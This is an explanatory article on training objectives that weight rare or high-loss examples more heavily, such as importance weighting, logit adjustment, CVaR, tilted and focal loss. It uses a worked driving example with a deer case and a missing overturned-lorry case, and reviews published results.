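# Training objectives that give rare examples more weight, and why they cannot cover events missing from the data

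## What average-loss training does with rare events

In machine learning, a tail-aware objective is a training rule that gives rare examples, or examples the model handles badly, more weight than a plain average would. Researchers developed such rules because the usual method, which lowers the model's average error, can produce a model that does well overall but fails in unusual situations.

### Training on an average

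A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns an input, such as a camera image of a road, into an output, such as "brake" or "keep going". Developers set the parameters using a training sample, a collection of recorded inputs paired with the right outputs. They also need a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is and is zero for a perfect answer. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The loss is about 0.05 if that probability was 95%, and about 4 if it was 1.8%.

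Ideally the developers would minimise the risk, which is the average loss over every case the model could meet in use, with each case counted according to its probability. Nobody knows those probabilities. The developers therefore put the empirical distribution in their place. It gives each of the n examples in the sample a probability of 1/n, and everything else a probability of zero. The average loss then becomes

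(1/n) × (loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n).

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model with the lowest value of this average. Clémençon and Sabourin (2025), in *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails*, describe it as the main paradigm of machine learning today. ERM is justified by a law of large numbers. The average over the sample approaches the true risk as the sample grows, provided that the examples are independent draws from the true distribution and the model is not too flexible for the amount of data (Varshney, 2016, *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*).

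The support of a distribution is the set of cases to which it gives positive probability. The support of the empirical distribution is just the n examples in the sample. The true distribution has a far larger support, since no two moments on a road are identical. This difference is usually harmless because most new cases closely resemble something in the sample, so sorting cases into kinds is more useful than comparing them individually. From here on, a rare event is a kind of case that has low probability but at least one example in the sample, and an absent event is a kind of case that can occur in the world but has no example in the sample.

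At each small step of training, the computer calculates the gradient for each example, meaning how fast the loss on that example would change with each parameter, and then shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss. In practice each step uses a random batch of examples, which gives the same gradient on average. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so each of the n examples contributes 1/n times its own gradient. A group of examples contributes its share of the sample times the mean gradient of its members.

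### The driving example

Suppose a fleet of cars has recorded 10,000 driving situations, and a model has the following losses after normal training.

| Situation | Examples | Loss per example | Contribution to the average | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,890 | 0.05 | 0.0495 | 84.6% |
| Fog | 100 | 0.5 | 0.0050 | 8.6% |
| Animal on the road | 10 | 4.0 | 0.0040 | 6.8% |
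| Overturned lorry | 0 | no data | 0 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | | 0.0585 | 100% |

The model's loss on animal cases is 80 times its loss on ordinary situations, yet the animal cases supply only about 7% of the average loss of 0.058. An overturned lorry appears once in 50,000 situations, and none happened to appear in these 10,000.

The proportions are realistic. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the driverless-taxi company Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for unusual situations. Automatic criteria selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept around 30% of that material, leaving 0.03% of the total. One category of unusual situation covers objects that do not belong on a road, such as animals and furniture.

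Under ERM, a much better response to animals counts for little because animals are so rare in the data. Suppose that a change to the model cut the loss on the ten animal situations from 4.0 to 1.0. The average loss over all 10,000 situations would fall by 10 × 3 / 10,000, or 0.003. If the same change also raised the loss on each of the 9,890 ordinary situations by slightly more than 0.003, from 0.05 to about 0.053, the old model would have the lower average loss, and ERM would select it.

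Ordinary cases make up a larger share of the total gradient size than of the total loss. With the logarithmic loss, the size of the gradient at the model's output is one minus the probability given to the right answer. This is 0.98 for an animal case and 0.049 for an ordinary one, a ratio of 20, while the losses differ by a factor of 80. Across the whole sample, animal cases contribute a little under 2% of the total gradient size. This is a rough measure of their influence because it ignores direction, and gradients from different examples can reinforce each other or cancel.

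Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025) prove the general point in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, a paper on mobile networks that have to keep working through disasters. For a given loss function, an event's contribution to the average goes to zero as its probability does. They conclude that a design based on average loss will not specifically prepare for extremely rare events, whichever loss function the designer picks. That conclusion is too strong for any one event of known frequency, because the proof holds the loss fixed while the probability shrinks. If the developers scored each animal case at 4,000 instead of 4, the ten cases would make up nearly 99% of the total. Matthiesen and colleagues consider adjusting the loss but think it infeasible in general because nobody can compute the probability of the most extreme events. That seems a good reply for a once-in-a-century disaster,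 but a weak one for events of known frequency, such as the deer cases.

In experiments, networks do learn to fit rare examples despite their small pull on training, but they fit them late. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, split the average loss into a majority part and a minority part, as in the table. They took a standard collection of 50,000 small images in ten classes and cut one class from 5,000 images to 50, which is 0.11% of what remained and close to the share of the animal cases. Accuracy on that class stayed near zero for about 60 passes through the data. A mid-sized image network needed almost four times as long to reach 90% accuracy on the small class as to reach 90% overall. These accuracies are on the training images, so they measure how late the network fitted the rare examples and are weaker evidence of its accuracy on new images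 of the same class.

Their mathematical analysis explains why the model learns the majority first. Under strong imbalance, almost any step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss. The exceptions occur close to solutions that fit only the majority, where the majority's gradient has nearly vanished and the minority's gradient can determine the direction of the step. On a two-class task with a minority of about 3%, the parameters of the majority-only solution and the full solution had a relative difference of only 0.6%, but training took 469 passes through the data to get from the first to the second.

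Other work finds the same delay. In the experiments of *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026), accuracy on the rare class even fell to 0% early in training before it recovered. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) traces the slowness to the gradient in a very simple model that only learns how frequent each class is. In this model, the gradient for a class equals the predicted probability minus the true probability. If the model gives a class a probability of 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.001, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but the gradient has a magnitude of only 0.0009.

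Imbalance alone does not guarantee the delay, however. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) points out that plain gradient descent fits all classes quickly if the examples have almost nothing in common, because it then learns each one independently. The delay arises when rare and common cases depend on the same parameters, as a deer at dusk and an empty road at dusk presumably do.

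### Three meanings of "tail"

Writers on this subject use "the tail" to mean improbable inputs, small classes or groups, or large losses. These meanings are easy to confuse because the animal cases fit all three, but a case can fit one without the others.

A model can have ordinary losses on rare inputs and small groups. A clear, straight road past a house painted in pink stripes is an improbable input, but the situation belongs to the large ordinary class, and the model's loss on it is the usual 0.05. Similarly, if one car in the fleet supplied only 20 of the recordings, on the same roads and in the same weather as the other cars, those 20 would form a small group with common inputs and ordinary losses. *TARS* (2026), a training method for recognising species in photographs, allows for such small classes by combining a class's rarity with the model's measured error on it, since the model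 may already recognise a rare species well.

Large losses on common inputs come mostly from mistakes in the data. If someone has labelled an empty road "brake", a good model gives that label a low probability and so has a high loss on a scene it handles correctly. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, contrast a crab mislabelled "lobster" with a real lobster against a cluttered background. The model needs better features or more varied training images to handle the lobster, while the crab only needs a corrected label. A training rule based only on the loss cannot tell the two apart, as *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) observes of methods that give priority to high-loss examples. In the driving data, ten wrong labels among the 9,890 ordinary scenes, each with a loss of 4, would add as much to the total loss as all the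 animal cases together.

Legitimate examples can also be hard without being rare. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025), which adds simulated scenes to real driving data, divides common situations into easy ones and ones that weather or lighting makes hard, and puts infrequent situations in a separate category. In many places, fog would count as a common but hard situation.

### Rarity in the data and harm in the world

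How rare something is in a sample depends partly on who collected the sample and where. The driving data set behind *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) counts night scenes as long-tail data because 88% of the scenes in an older reference collection took place by day, though night driving is not rare in the world. It also counts lane changes as long-tail because of their low frequency. The Waymo collection has the opposite distortion because its 4,021 segments were chosen for being unusual. Situations that made up 0.03% of the logs fill nearly all of it.

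A loss function measures prediction error, but equally large errors can cause different amounts of harm. Varshney gives this as one of several objections to relying on average loss where safety is at stake. A half-metre steering error is harmless on an empty road but may kill a nearby cyclist. A loss that compares only the predicted steering with the correct steering scores both errors the same. He also notes that a system in use handles a limited number of cases. A low average loss over all possible cases does not ensure that a patient's one diagnosis is correct.

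The average also doesn't show how the losses are spread. A model with a loss of 0.058 in every situation would have the same average as the model in the table, which has a loss of 4.0 on animals, so ERM would rate the two equally. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) calls a model unsafe if it combines a low mean error with a heavy upper tail of losses. Some researchers therefore minimise a different objective. *Safe Start* (2026) considers objectives that add a weighted measure of extreme risk to the expected loss. One such measure is the conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst fraction of cases.

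A fleet that meets a million situations a day would come across about 1,000 animals and 20 overturned lorries. Real crashes resemble both the fog cases and the lorry. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), escalated an investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software after identifying nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. Its findings concern the software's failure to detect that its cameras were impaired and to warn drivers in time. They do not establish whether the training objective played a part. In May 2021 a Tesla struck an overturned lorry on a Californian freeway at about 2:30 in the morning, and the driver died. Highway authorities said the car may have been on Autopilot, the Los Angeles Times (2021) reported in *Tesla driver in fatal California crash had posted videos of himself*.

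The developers can find the ten examples of the animal on the road and multiply their losses by an importance weight, a factor that makes an example count for more than it would in a plain average. Matthiesen and colleagues accept that ERM permits adjustments of this kind, provided the events in question are in the training data. The overturned lorry is not, so its contribution to the average is zero whatever the parameters are, and it has no effect on any step of training. The model will still produce some output when it encounters one, and the output may even be right if the lorry looks enough like a stationary car. But as Varshney says of regions without examples, the output there depends entirely on the model's inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a model and its training method to fill gaps in one way rather than another.

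What does extra weight do for a rare event when the sample has only a few examples of it? And can any choice of weights help with an event that is missing from the sample?

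## Weighting examples by how rare they are

Once developers have decided what mix of cases the model should handle well, an identity from statistics gives the importance weight a rare event should have.

### Importance weights

Let P be the distribution that produced the data, and let Q be the target distribution, the mix of cases on which the developers want a low average loss. A case x has probability p(x) under P and q(x) under Q. The average loss under Q is the sum of q(x) × loss(x) over all cases. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) changes nothing, so

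E_Q[loss] = Σ q(x) · loss(x) = Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · loss(x) = E_P[(q/p) · loss],

where E_Q and E_P stand for averages under the two distributions. The last expression is an average under P, and the developers have a sample from P. They can therefore estimate the loss under Q by giving each example the importance weight q(x)/p(x). For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum and densities replace probabilities. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits the method to a paper that Hidetoshi Shimodaira published in 2000.

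The division only makes sense if p(x) is positive wherever q(x) is, which *Stratified Learning* (2021) states as the support of P containing the support of Q. Overturned lorries meet this condition on the road, where they have a nonzero probability of occurring, but the fleet's sample contains none. A later section discusses this problem.

Suppose the developers of the driving model want the three recorded kinds of situation to count equally. Each kind then has a target probability of one third, and each animal case gets a weight of (1/3)/0.001, or about 333.

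| Situation | Share of the data | Importance weight | Share of total loss, unweighted | Share of total loss, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0.34 | 84.6% | 1.1% |
| Fog | 1% | 33.3 | 8.6% | 11.0% |
| Animal on the road | 0.1% | 333 | 6.8% | 87.9% |

Under ERM, a model that cuts the loss on animal cases from 4 to 1 has a worse overall score if its loss on ordinary cases rises by slightly more than 0.003. With these equal weights, it has a better overall score as long as that rise is less than 3. A model with a loss of 3 on ordinary roads gives the right action a probability of only 5%, so equal weighting could favour a car that is too unreliable for ordinary driving.

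The weights also make the average less reliable, because a few examples now dominate it. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

The formula for effective sample size assumes that the losses are independent and all have variance σ². Their weighted average then has variance σ² · Σw²/(Σw)², while a plain average of m examples has variance σ²/m. The effective sample size is the value of m that makes these variances equal. In the driving data, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 1,223,000, so the effective sample size is 100,000,000/1,223,000, or about 82. The margin of error is 11 times as wide as with 10,000 equally weighted examples.

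The ten animal cases account for 91% of the sum of squares. Recording another 10,000 ordinary situations would leave the effective sample size at 82, but recording ten more animal cases would raise it to about 150. These figures are rough, since losses on animal cases probably vary more than losses on an empty road.

### Measuring how rare something is

Nobody knows the probability of a particular camera image, so developers measure the rarity of something simpler. They count the examples in each class if the data have class labels. The classes in the driving data are outputs such as "brake" and "keep going", and either may be right in fog. To count the foggy examples, developers would need a separate group label, perhaps from weather records.

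Counts depend on how finely the developers divide the cases, even when the situations on the road are the same. Suppose nine of the ten animals are deer and one is a horse. Under the single label "animal", the horse gets the same weight as each deer, although it is rarer. If the developers make deer and horses separate kinds and weight all four kinds equally, the one horse recording counts 2,500 times and the effective sample size drops from 82 to 14.

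Continuous outcomes, such as how hard to brake, have no classes to count. Developers usually estimate the density of these outcomes by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every observed value and averages the bumps. *HypUC* (2023), a method for predicting medical quantities from electrocardiograms, weights each example by the inverse of this density raised to an adjustable power.

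The width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, matters most for the rarest values. Around a common value, many bumps overlap and the estimate changes little with their width. A value far from all others lies under its own bump alone, so doubling the width halves both the height of that bump and the estimated density. An inverse-density weight then doubles. The weight on the most extreme example thus depends on a setting that somebody picked. *DADIR* (2026), a framework for data with unevenly distributed outcomes, also requires choosing the shape of the bump, the resolution of the grid and a minimum amount of support.

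DenseWeight, which Steininger and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids huge weights. As *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* (2025) describes it, the method rescales the estimated density to run from 0 to 1 and inverts it. With a strength setting s and a tiny floor ε, the weight before a final rescaling is

weight = max(1 − s × rescaled density, ε).

At s = 0 all weights are equal, and at s = 1 the most common outcome gets almost no weight. But the formula hardly separates rare outcomes from very rare ones. An outcome with a hundredth of the peak density gets a weight of 0.99, and one with a thousandth gets 0.999, whereas inverse-density weights for the two would differ by a factor of ten. There is a reason to limit the weights of rare cases, because *Local distribution-based adaptive oversampling for imbalanced regression* (2025) warns that training can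 become unstable if they are too large.

Density estimates break down when each example consists of many numbers, as a camera image does, with hundreds of thousands. If 10,000 examples have one number each, spread evenly between 0 and 1, a window of width 0.1 holds about 1,000 of them. If each example has more numbers, spread the same way, and the window has width 0.1 in each, it holds about 100 examples with two numbers, one with four, and on average a millionth of an example with ten. Every example then appears to be alone, so all of them look equally rare.

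Researchers get around this by first reducing each example to a single number. *Dynamics-Aware Weighting for Deep Learning Forecasts of Chaotic Systems* (2026) applies DenseWeight to a system whose state is a field of values, and replaces the field with its overall magnitude before estimating the density. Two fields with the same magnitude get the same weight, even if their patterns are very different. Similarly, if road images were reduced to their average brightness, an image with a deer on the road would get about the same weight as one without.

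### Softer weights for rare classes

Before 2019, the standard way to handle classes of uneven size was to weight examples by inverse class frequency, so that all classes count equally. This did poorly on large, very uneven data sets, and some researchers switched to the inverse square root of the class size. In *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019) sought a compromise with a better theoretical basis. They reasoned that each additional image of a class adds less new information than the one before, because it is more likely to be a near-duplicate.

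Their model assumes that a class contains N distinct prototypes. A new image either repeats something already in the sample or adds one new unit. If the first n − 1 images cover E(n − 1) prototypes on average, the next image is a repeat with probability E(n − 1)/N. So E(n) = 1 + β · E(n − 1), with β = (N − 1)/N, and starting from E(1) = 1 this gives

E(n) = (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β).

Cui and colleagues call E(n) the "effective number of samples" and weight each class by 1/E(n). They point out that it differs from the effective sample size used in statistics. Setting β to 0 weights all examples equally, and letting β approach 1 gives inverse-frequency weights. In principle each class has its own N, but Cui and colleagues use one N for a whole data set because they have no good way to find a value for each class.

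By the same identity, any set of weights implies a target distribution, in which the probability of each kind of example is that kind's share of the total weight.

| Weighting rule | Weight of an animal case relative to an ordinary one | Implied target share of animals | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 1 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Inverse square root | 31 | 2.8% | 4,230 |
| Class-balanced, β = 0.999 | 100 | 8.4% | 1,170 |
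| Inverse frequency | 989 | 33.3% | 82 |

The result depends heavily on β. Cui and colleagues tried values from 0.9 to 0.9999, and over that range the relative weight of an animal case rises from 1.5 to about 630. The best value varied between datasets. On a ten-class image collection it was always 0.9999, which is close to weighting by inverse frequency. On a 100-class collection whose largest class was 200 times as large as its smallest, 0.9999 raised the error of a standard network from 65.2% to 74.5%, while 0.9 lowered it slightly, to 64.3%.

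### Logit adjustment

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, correct the model's scores instead of weighting its losses. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given an image x is proportional to P(x | y) × P(y), where P(y) is the frequency of the class. If all classes were equally common, only P(x | y) would matter. Dividing by P(y) therefore converts the probabilities to a world of equal classes, and on the logarithmic scale of the scores this means

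adjusted score for y = score for y − log P(y).

Suppose the car has a classifier that labels the type of situation, and it gives a blurred shape a 95% probability of "ordinary" and 5% of "animal". Dividing these probabilities by the class frequencies, 0.989 and 0.001, and rescaling them to sum to 100% raises "animal" from 5% to 98%. The adjusted classifier reports an animal whenever the original probability is above about 0.1%. If the original probabilities are accurate, about 999 out of 1,000 reports at that threshold are false alarms.

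Developers can make the correction after training or build it into the loss. To build it into the loss, they add log P(y) to each score during training and leave it out when they use the model. To get a low loss on an animal case, the network then has to score "animal" above "ordinary" by an extra log(989), or 6.9. Researchers also call this training version Balanced Softmax.

With unlimited data, both versions minimise the balanced error, the average of each class's error rate. Inverse-frequency weights do too, but Menon and colleagues note that such weights have little effect on a network that can fit every training example (a later section examines this). In their tests, the adjusted loss cut the balanced error from 53.1% to 48.9% on ImageNet-LT, a set of photographs with artificially uneven classes, and from 38.7% to 33.6% on iNaturalist, a set of species photographs with naturally uneven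 classes.

The method assumes that the training examples of each class are representative of those the model will encounter in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that a rare class has too few training images to ensure this. For example, the ten animal cases may all be deer in daylight, and adjusting for how few there are cannot correct that.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

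In a 2026 paper, *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, Wang, Tong and colleagues compared the older weighting rules on the 100-class collection at three levels of imbalance. Imbalance is the ratio of the largest class's size to the smallest's. The figures are accuracies.

| Weighting rule | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 41.6% | 36.8% |
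| Inverse square root | 47.9% | 42.5% | 35.7% |
| Class-balanced | 48.1% | 43.3% | 39.1% |
| Inverse frequency | 47.7% | 38.2% | 25.3% |

Inverse-frequency weights help a little when the class imbalance is 50 to 1 but do serious damage at 200 to 1, where the smallest class has only two or three images. The class-balanced loss helps at every ratio tested, but never by more than three percentage points. Its advantage on iNaturalist has since disappeared. In 2019, Cui and colleagues reported 61.1% accuracy with the class-balanced loss, against 57.1% for a plain network of the same size. *Class Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long Tailed Learning* (2026) lists the same 61.1% for the class-balanced loss but 61.7% for plain training.

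Logit adjustment has performed better. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ImageNet-LT, whose 1,000 classes have between 5 and 1,280 training images each. The test set has the same number of images from every class. Researchers conventionally report accuracy separately for classes with more than 100 training images, with 20 to 100, and with fewer than 20 (*CUE*, 2026).

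| Training | All classes | Over 100 images | 20 to 100 | Under 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 46.0% | 68.8% | 47.0% | 22.4% |
| Logit-adjusted loss | 51.0% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 38.2% |
| Logit-adjusted loss, then retraining of the last layer on class-balanced batches | 49.4% | 54.5% | 48.5% | 45.1% |

The adjusted loss raises accuracy by 16 points on the rarest classes and lowers it by 5 on the most common. The third method in effect corrects for class size twice. It gains another 7 points on the rarest classes, but the common ones lose 9 and overall accuracy falls. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) found the same pattern with balanced sampling and logit adjustment combined on the 100-class collection.

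A test set with equal numbers of examples per class favours methods that treat classes equally. In *SciLT*, Chen and Su (2026) kept the natural class frequencies in their medical test sets and reported both accuracy over all images and average accuracy per class. On a set of chest X-rays, logit adjustment raised the class average from 13.6% to 24.6% but cut accuracy over all images from 41.0% to 22.2%.

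Pretraining on other data now makes a larger difference than any of these corrections. *Unsupervised Long-Tailed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned images, scores 59.7% on ImageNet-LT without any training on that dataset. The best fine-tuned models in Chen and Su's comparison reach 77%. The rare classes of ImageNet-LT are rare only because researchers removed images of them, so CLIP's training data probably included plenty of examples of them. On the chest X-rays, however, a fine-tuned CLIP model did worse than a small network trained from scratch.

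The trade-off between common and rare classes persists in pretrained models. *LT-Soups* (Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned CLIP with a logit-adjusted loss in two ways. Changing a few parameters gave an average accuracy of 76.4% on rare classes and 84.3% on common ones, while changing all of them gave 70.2% and 87.0%. Both used the same correction for class frequency, so that correction alone does not determine the balance.

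### Losses that weight extreme outcomes

Weather forecasters face a related problem, because their models output a probability for every possible wind speed and storms are rare. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, studied two-day forecasts for 124 British weather stations. The usual loss is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every speed x, it compares the forecast probability F(x) that the wind will be at most x with what happened, and adds up the squared differences:

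CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[observed speed ≤ x])² dx,

where the bracketed term is 1 if the observed speed was at most x and 0 otherwise.

Multiplying this loss by a larger weight when the observed wind was strong distorts the forecast. Suppose the true chance of a storm is 10% and stormy days count nine times as much as others. Stormy days and other days then each contribute 0.9 to the expected weight, so the forecast with the lowest expected loss gives a storm a 50% chance. These weights train the model for a climate in which half of all days are stormy, as the importance-weighting identity shows. When Wessel and colleagues trained a model with weights of this kind, its score on days with extreme wind improved by 26%, but its forecasts of whether extreme wind would occur became 18% worse because it predicted such wind far too often.

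They therefore recommend weighting the speeds x in the integral instead of the observed outcome. The threshold-weighted CRPS integrates only over speeds above a threshold, so errors below it no longer count. A forecaster still gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. With the threshold at the 90th percentile of wind speed, training on this loss improved the tail score by about 1.3% on average. The score over all wind speeds became 3.6% worse with one family of forecast distributions and 2.9% worse with another.

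A weighted loss can only make this trade if the model cannot fit calm and stormy days equally well. These models have only a few parameters. Adding the ordinary CRPS to 20 times the tail score kept nearly all of the gain in the tail and, with the first family, reduced the overall loss of skill to 1.6%. The method also needs a lot of data. Wessel and colleagues found consistent gains only when they pooled many stations, and they needed more stations for higher thresholds.

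### Choosing the target

Wang and colleagues criticize existing weighting schemes for rarely having a defined goal. The goal matters because the same change in training can improve one average loss and worsen another. In the driving example, suppose that heavier weights lower the loss on animal cases from 4.0 to 1.0 and on fog from 0.5 to 0.3, but raise the loss on ordinary situations from 0.05 to 0.15. The average loss drops from 1.52 to 0.48 if the three kinds count equally, but rises from 0.058 to 0.152 if they are weighted by how often the fleet recorded them.

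If fog stays at 1% of the target, the new model is better only if animals make up more than about 3.1% of it, 31 times their share of the data. Developers could have good reason to choose such a target, for example if the cars are going to a region with far more deer. The target is then a forecast that someone can check. Developers might instead keep the recorded frequencies and decide that a given loss on an animal case does more than 32 times as much harm as the same loss on an ordinary one. They cannot derive that judgement about harm from counts of past situations.

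## Weighting examples by how badly the model does on them

The importance weights in the previous section come from counts. Developers have to decide in advance which kinds of situation to count, and the weights stay the same throughout training. Other tail-aware objectives compute the weights from the model's losses, so developers don't have to label which examples contain fog or deer. An example with a large loss gets more weight, whatever kind of situation it shows, and its weight falls once the model has learned to handle it.

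### Value at risk and CVaR

Two measures from finance describe the largest losses in a set. Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest loss that at most a fraction α of cases exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases.

With α = 1%, the tail of the driving data consists of 100 of the 10,000 situations. These are the ten animal cases and 90 of the 100 fog cases (the fog losses are all equal, so it does not matter which 90). The VaR is 0.5, the loss on a fog case. The CVaR is (10 × 4.0 + 90 × 0.5)/100, or 0.85, while the average over all situations is 0.058. With α = 0.1%, the tail contains only the ten animal cases, and the CVaR is 4.0. With α = 100%, the CVaR is the plain average.

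VaR depends on where the tail begins, not on how large the losses in it are. If the loss on animal cases rose from 4 to 40, the VaR at 1% would still be 0.5, but the CVaR would rise to 4.45. VaR is also hard to minimise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, notes that practitioners seldom use it and often replace it with CVaR, which is never smaller than VaR and is convex if the losses are. Convexity makes minimisation easier because any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum.

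### Two formulas for CVaR

In 2000, the optimisation researchers Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that gives the CVaR without sorting the losses:

CVaR = min over τ of { τ + (1/α) · E[(loss − τ)+] }.

Here τ is a trial threshold, and (loss − τ)+ is the amount by which a loss exceeds τ, or zero if it does not. E averages this excess over all cases. Cases outside the tail contribute nothing, so dividing by α converts the result to an average over the tail.

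At τ = 0.5 in the driving example, the ten animal cases each exceed the threshold by 3.5, and no other case exceeds it. The average excess is 10 × 3.5/10,000, or 0.0035. Dividing by 0.01 gives 0.35, and adding τ gives the CVaR, 0.85. Other thresholds give larger results, such as 0.895 at τ = 0.05 and 1.3 at τ = 1.

The minimum lies at the VaR because of how the two terms change with τ. Raising τ slightly increases the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by that amount times the fraction of cases above τ, divided by α. The sum therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of cases lie above τ. Since minimizing the sum finds the right τ, developers can adjust τ and the model's parameters together, with only one extra number to optimize.

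The second formula, called the dual form, describes CVaR as the result of an adversary's choice. The adversary assigns each of the n examples a share q of the total weight and tries to make the average loss as large as possible:

CVaR = max over q of Σ qᵢ · lossᵢ, where each qᵢ is between 0 and 1/(αn) and the qᵢ add up to 1.

A plain average gives each example a share of 1/n, so the adversary can multiply an example's weight by at most 1/α. Its best strategy is to give the examples with the largest losses the maximum share until no weight is left. At α = 1%, the 100 examples with the largest losses each get a share of 1/100, which is 100 times their share in a plain average, and the other 9,900 get no weight. The effective sample size is 100 at α = 1% and 10 at α = 0.1%, compared with 82 for the inverse-frequency weights in the previous section.

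### Tilted losses

CVaR has a sharp edge, since a case just outside the tail has no influence at all. The tilted loss has no such edge. It is an average in which each example's weight grows exponentially with its loss, at a rate t:

tilted loss = (1/t) · log( mean of exp(t · loss) ).

At t = 1, the exponentials are 1.05 for an ordinary situation, 1.65 for fog and 54.6 for an animal. Their mean over the 10,000 situations is 1.111, and its logarithm is 0.105. The exponential makes large losses dominate the mean, and the logarithm and the division by t return the result to the scale of a loss.

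Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, worked out what this does to training. The gradient of the tilted loss is a weighted average of the examples' own gradients, and example i has the weight

exp(t · lossᵢ) / Σ exp(t · lossⱼ).

The table shows these weights for the driving data, with CVaR for comparison.

| Objective | Weight on ordinary cases | Weight on fog | Weight on animals | Value of the objective |
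|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.058 |
| CVaR, α = 1% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.85 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.0 |
| Tilted, t = 1 | 93.6% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 0.105 |
| Tilted, t = 2 | 26.7% | 0.7% | 72.7% | 0.706 |
| Tilted, t = 3 | 0.7% | 0.03% | 99.3% | 1.70 |

Fog cases dominate the CVaR at 1% because they far outnumber animal cases. In the other objective, at t = 2, fog has less weight than in a plain average because the few animal cases take most of the total. The weights also change as the model learns. If the loss on animals fell from 4 to 1, an animal case at t = 1 would count 2.6 times as much as an ordinary one instead of 52 times.

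Li and colleagues prove that as t increases, the best model's largest loss never rises and its average loss never falls. Their proof covers a class of simple models that includes linear and logistic regression, but not neural networks. As t approaches infinity, the objective depends only on the largest loss.

A value of t is meaningful only relative to the scale of the losses. The formula uses only the product of t and the loss, so halving the unit of loss has the same effect on the weights as doubling t. An α of 1%, however, selects the same 100 situations on any scale.

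With a negative t, large losses get less weight. At t = −1, the share of the animal cases falls from 0.1% to about 0.002%. That would be a bad choice for the driving model, whose largest losses come from rare cases it needs to learn, but it helps if the largest losses come from errors in the data. Li and colleagues gave random labels to some of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. With 40% of the labels corrupted, accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 71.9% with plain training, 76.8% with training at t = −2, and 82.0% for a network trained only on the images with correct labels. With 80% corrupted, the accuracies were 28.4%, 45.5% and 79.2%.

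Tilting can also use a quantity other than the loss. *Learning Response-Statistic Shifts and Parametric Roll Episodes from Wave–Vessel Time Series* (2026) weights examples exponentially by the size of a ship's response to waves, so a violent roll counts for more even if the model already predicts it well, much as it would under the rarity weights in the previous section.

### Focal loss

Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017 for finding objects in images, where regions of plain background vastly outnumber the objects. It multiplies the logarithmic loss by a discount that depends on p, the probability the model gave to the right answer:

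focal loss = (1 − p)^γ × (−log p).

With γ = 2, a common choice, the discount factor is 0.0024 for an ordinary driving situation, 0.15 for fog and 0.96 for an animal. The animal cases then make up 81% of the total loss, up from 6.8%. Focal loss does this by shrinking the loss on easy examples while leaving the loss on hard ones almost unchanged. An example with a loss of 8 counts about twice as much as one with a loss of 4, whereas tilting at t = 1 gives it 55 times the weight. Focal loss is therefore less sensitive than tilting to a single extreme example. It is also simpler to compute, because each example's factor depends only on that example.

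### Setting the trade-off

Developers who care about both ordinary driving and the tail can minimise a regularised objective, which adds a tail term to the average:

average loss + λ · CVaR.

Every example has a weight of 1. The value of α determines which examples are in the tail, and each of those gets an extra λ/α. With α = 1% and λ = 0.1, a tail example counts 11 times as much as one outside the tail.

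*Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2021), a survey of alternatives to the average loss, shows that CVaR and the tilted loss with positive t each equal the average loss plus a penalty that is never negative. In the driving example, the penalty is 0.79 for CVaR at 1% and 0.047 for the tilted loss at t = 1. The survey also covers tail terms with a fixed threshold, such as the average amount by which losses exceed 1.0. Such a term becomes zero once every loss is below the threshold, whereas CVaR at 1% always averages the worst 1% of losses, even if the model handles those examples acceptably.

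The change to the driving model at the end of the previous section lowers the losses on animals and fog but triples the loss on ordinary situations. The objective and its setting determine whether this counts as an improvement.

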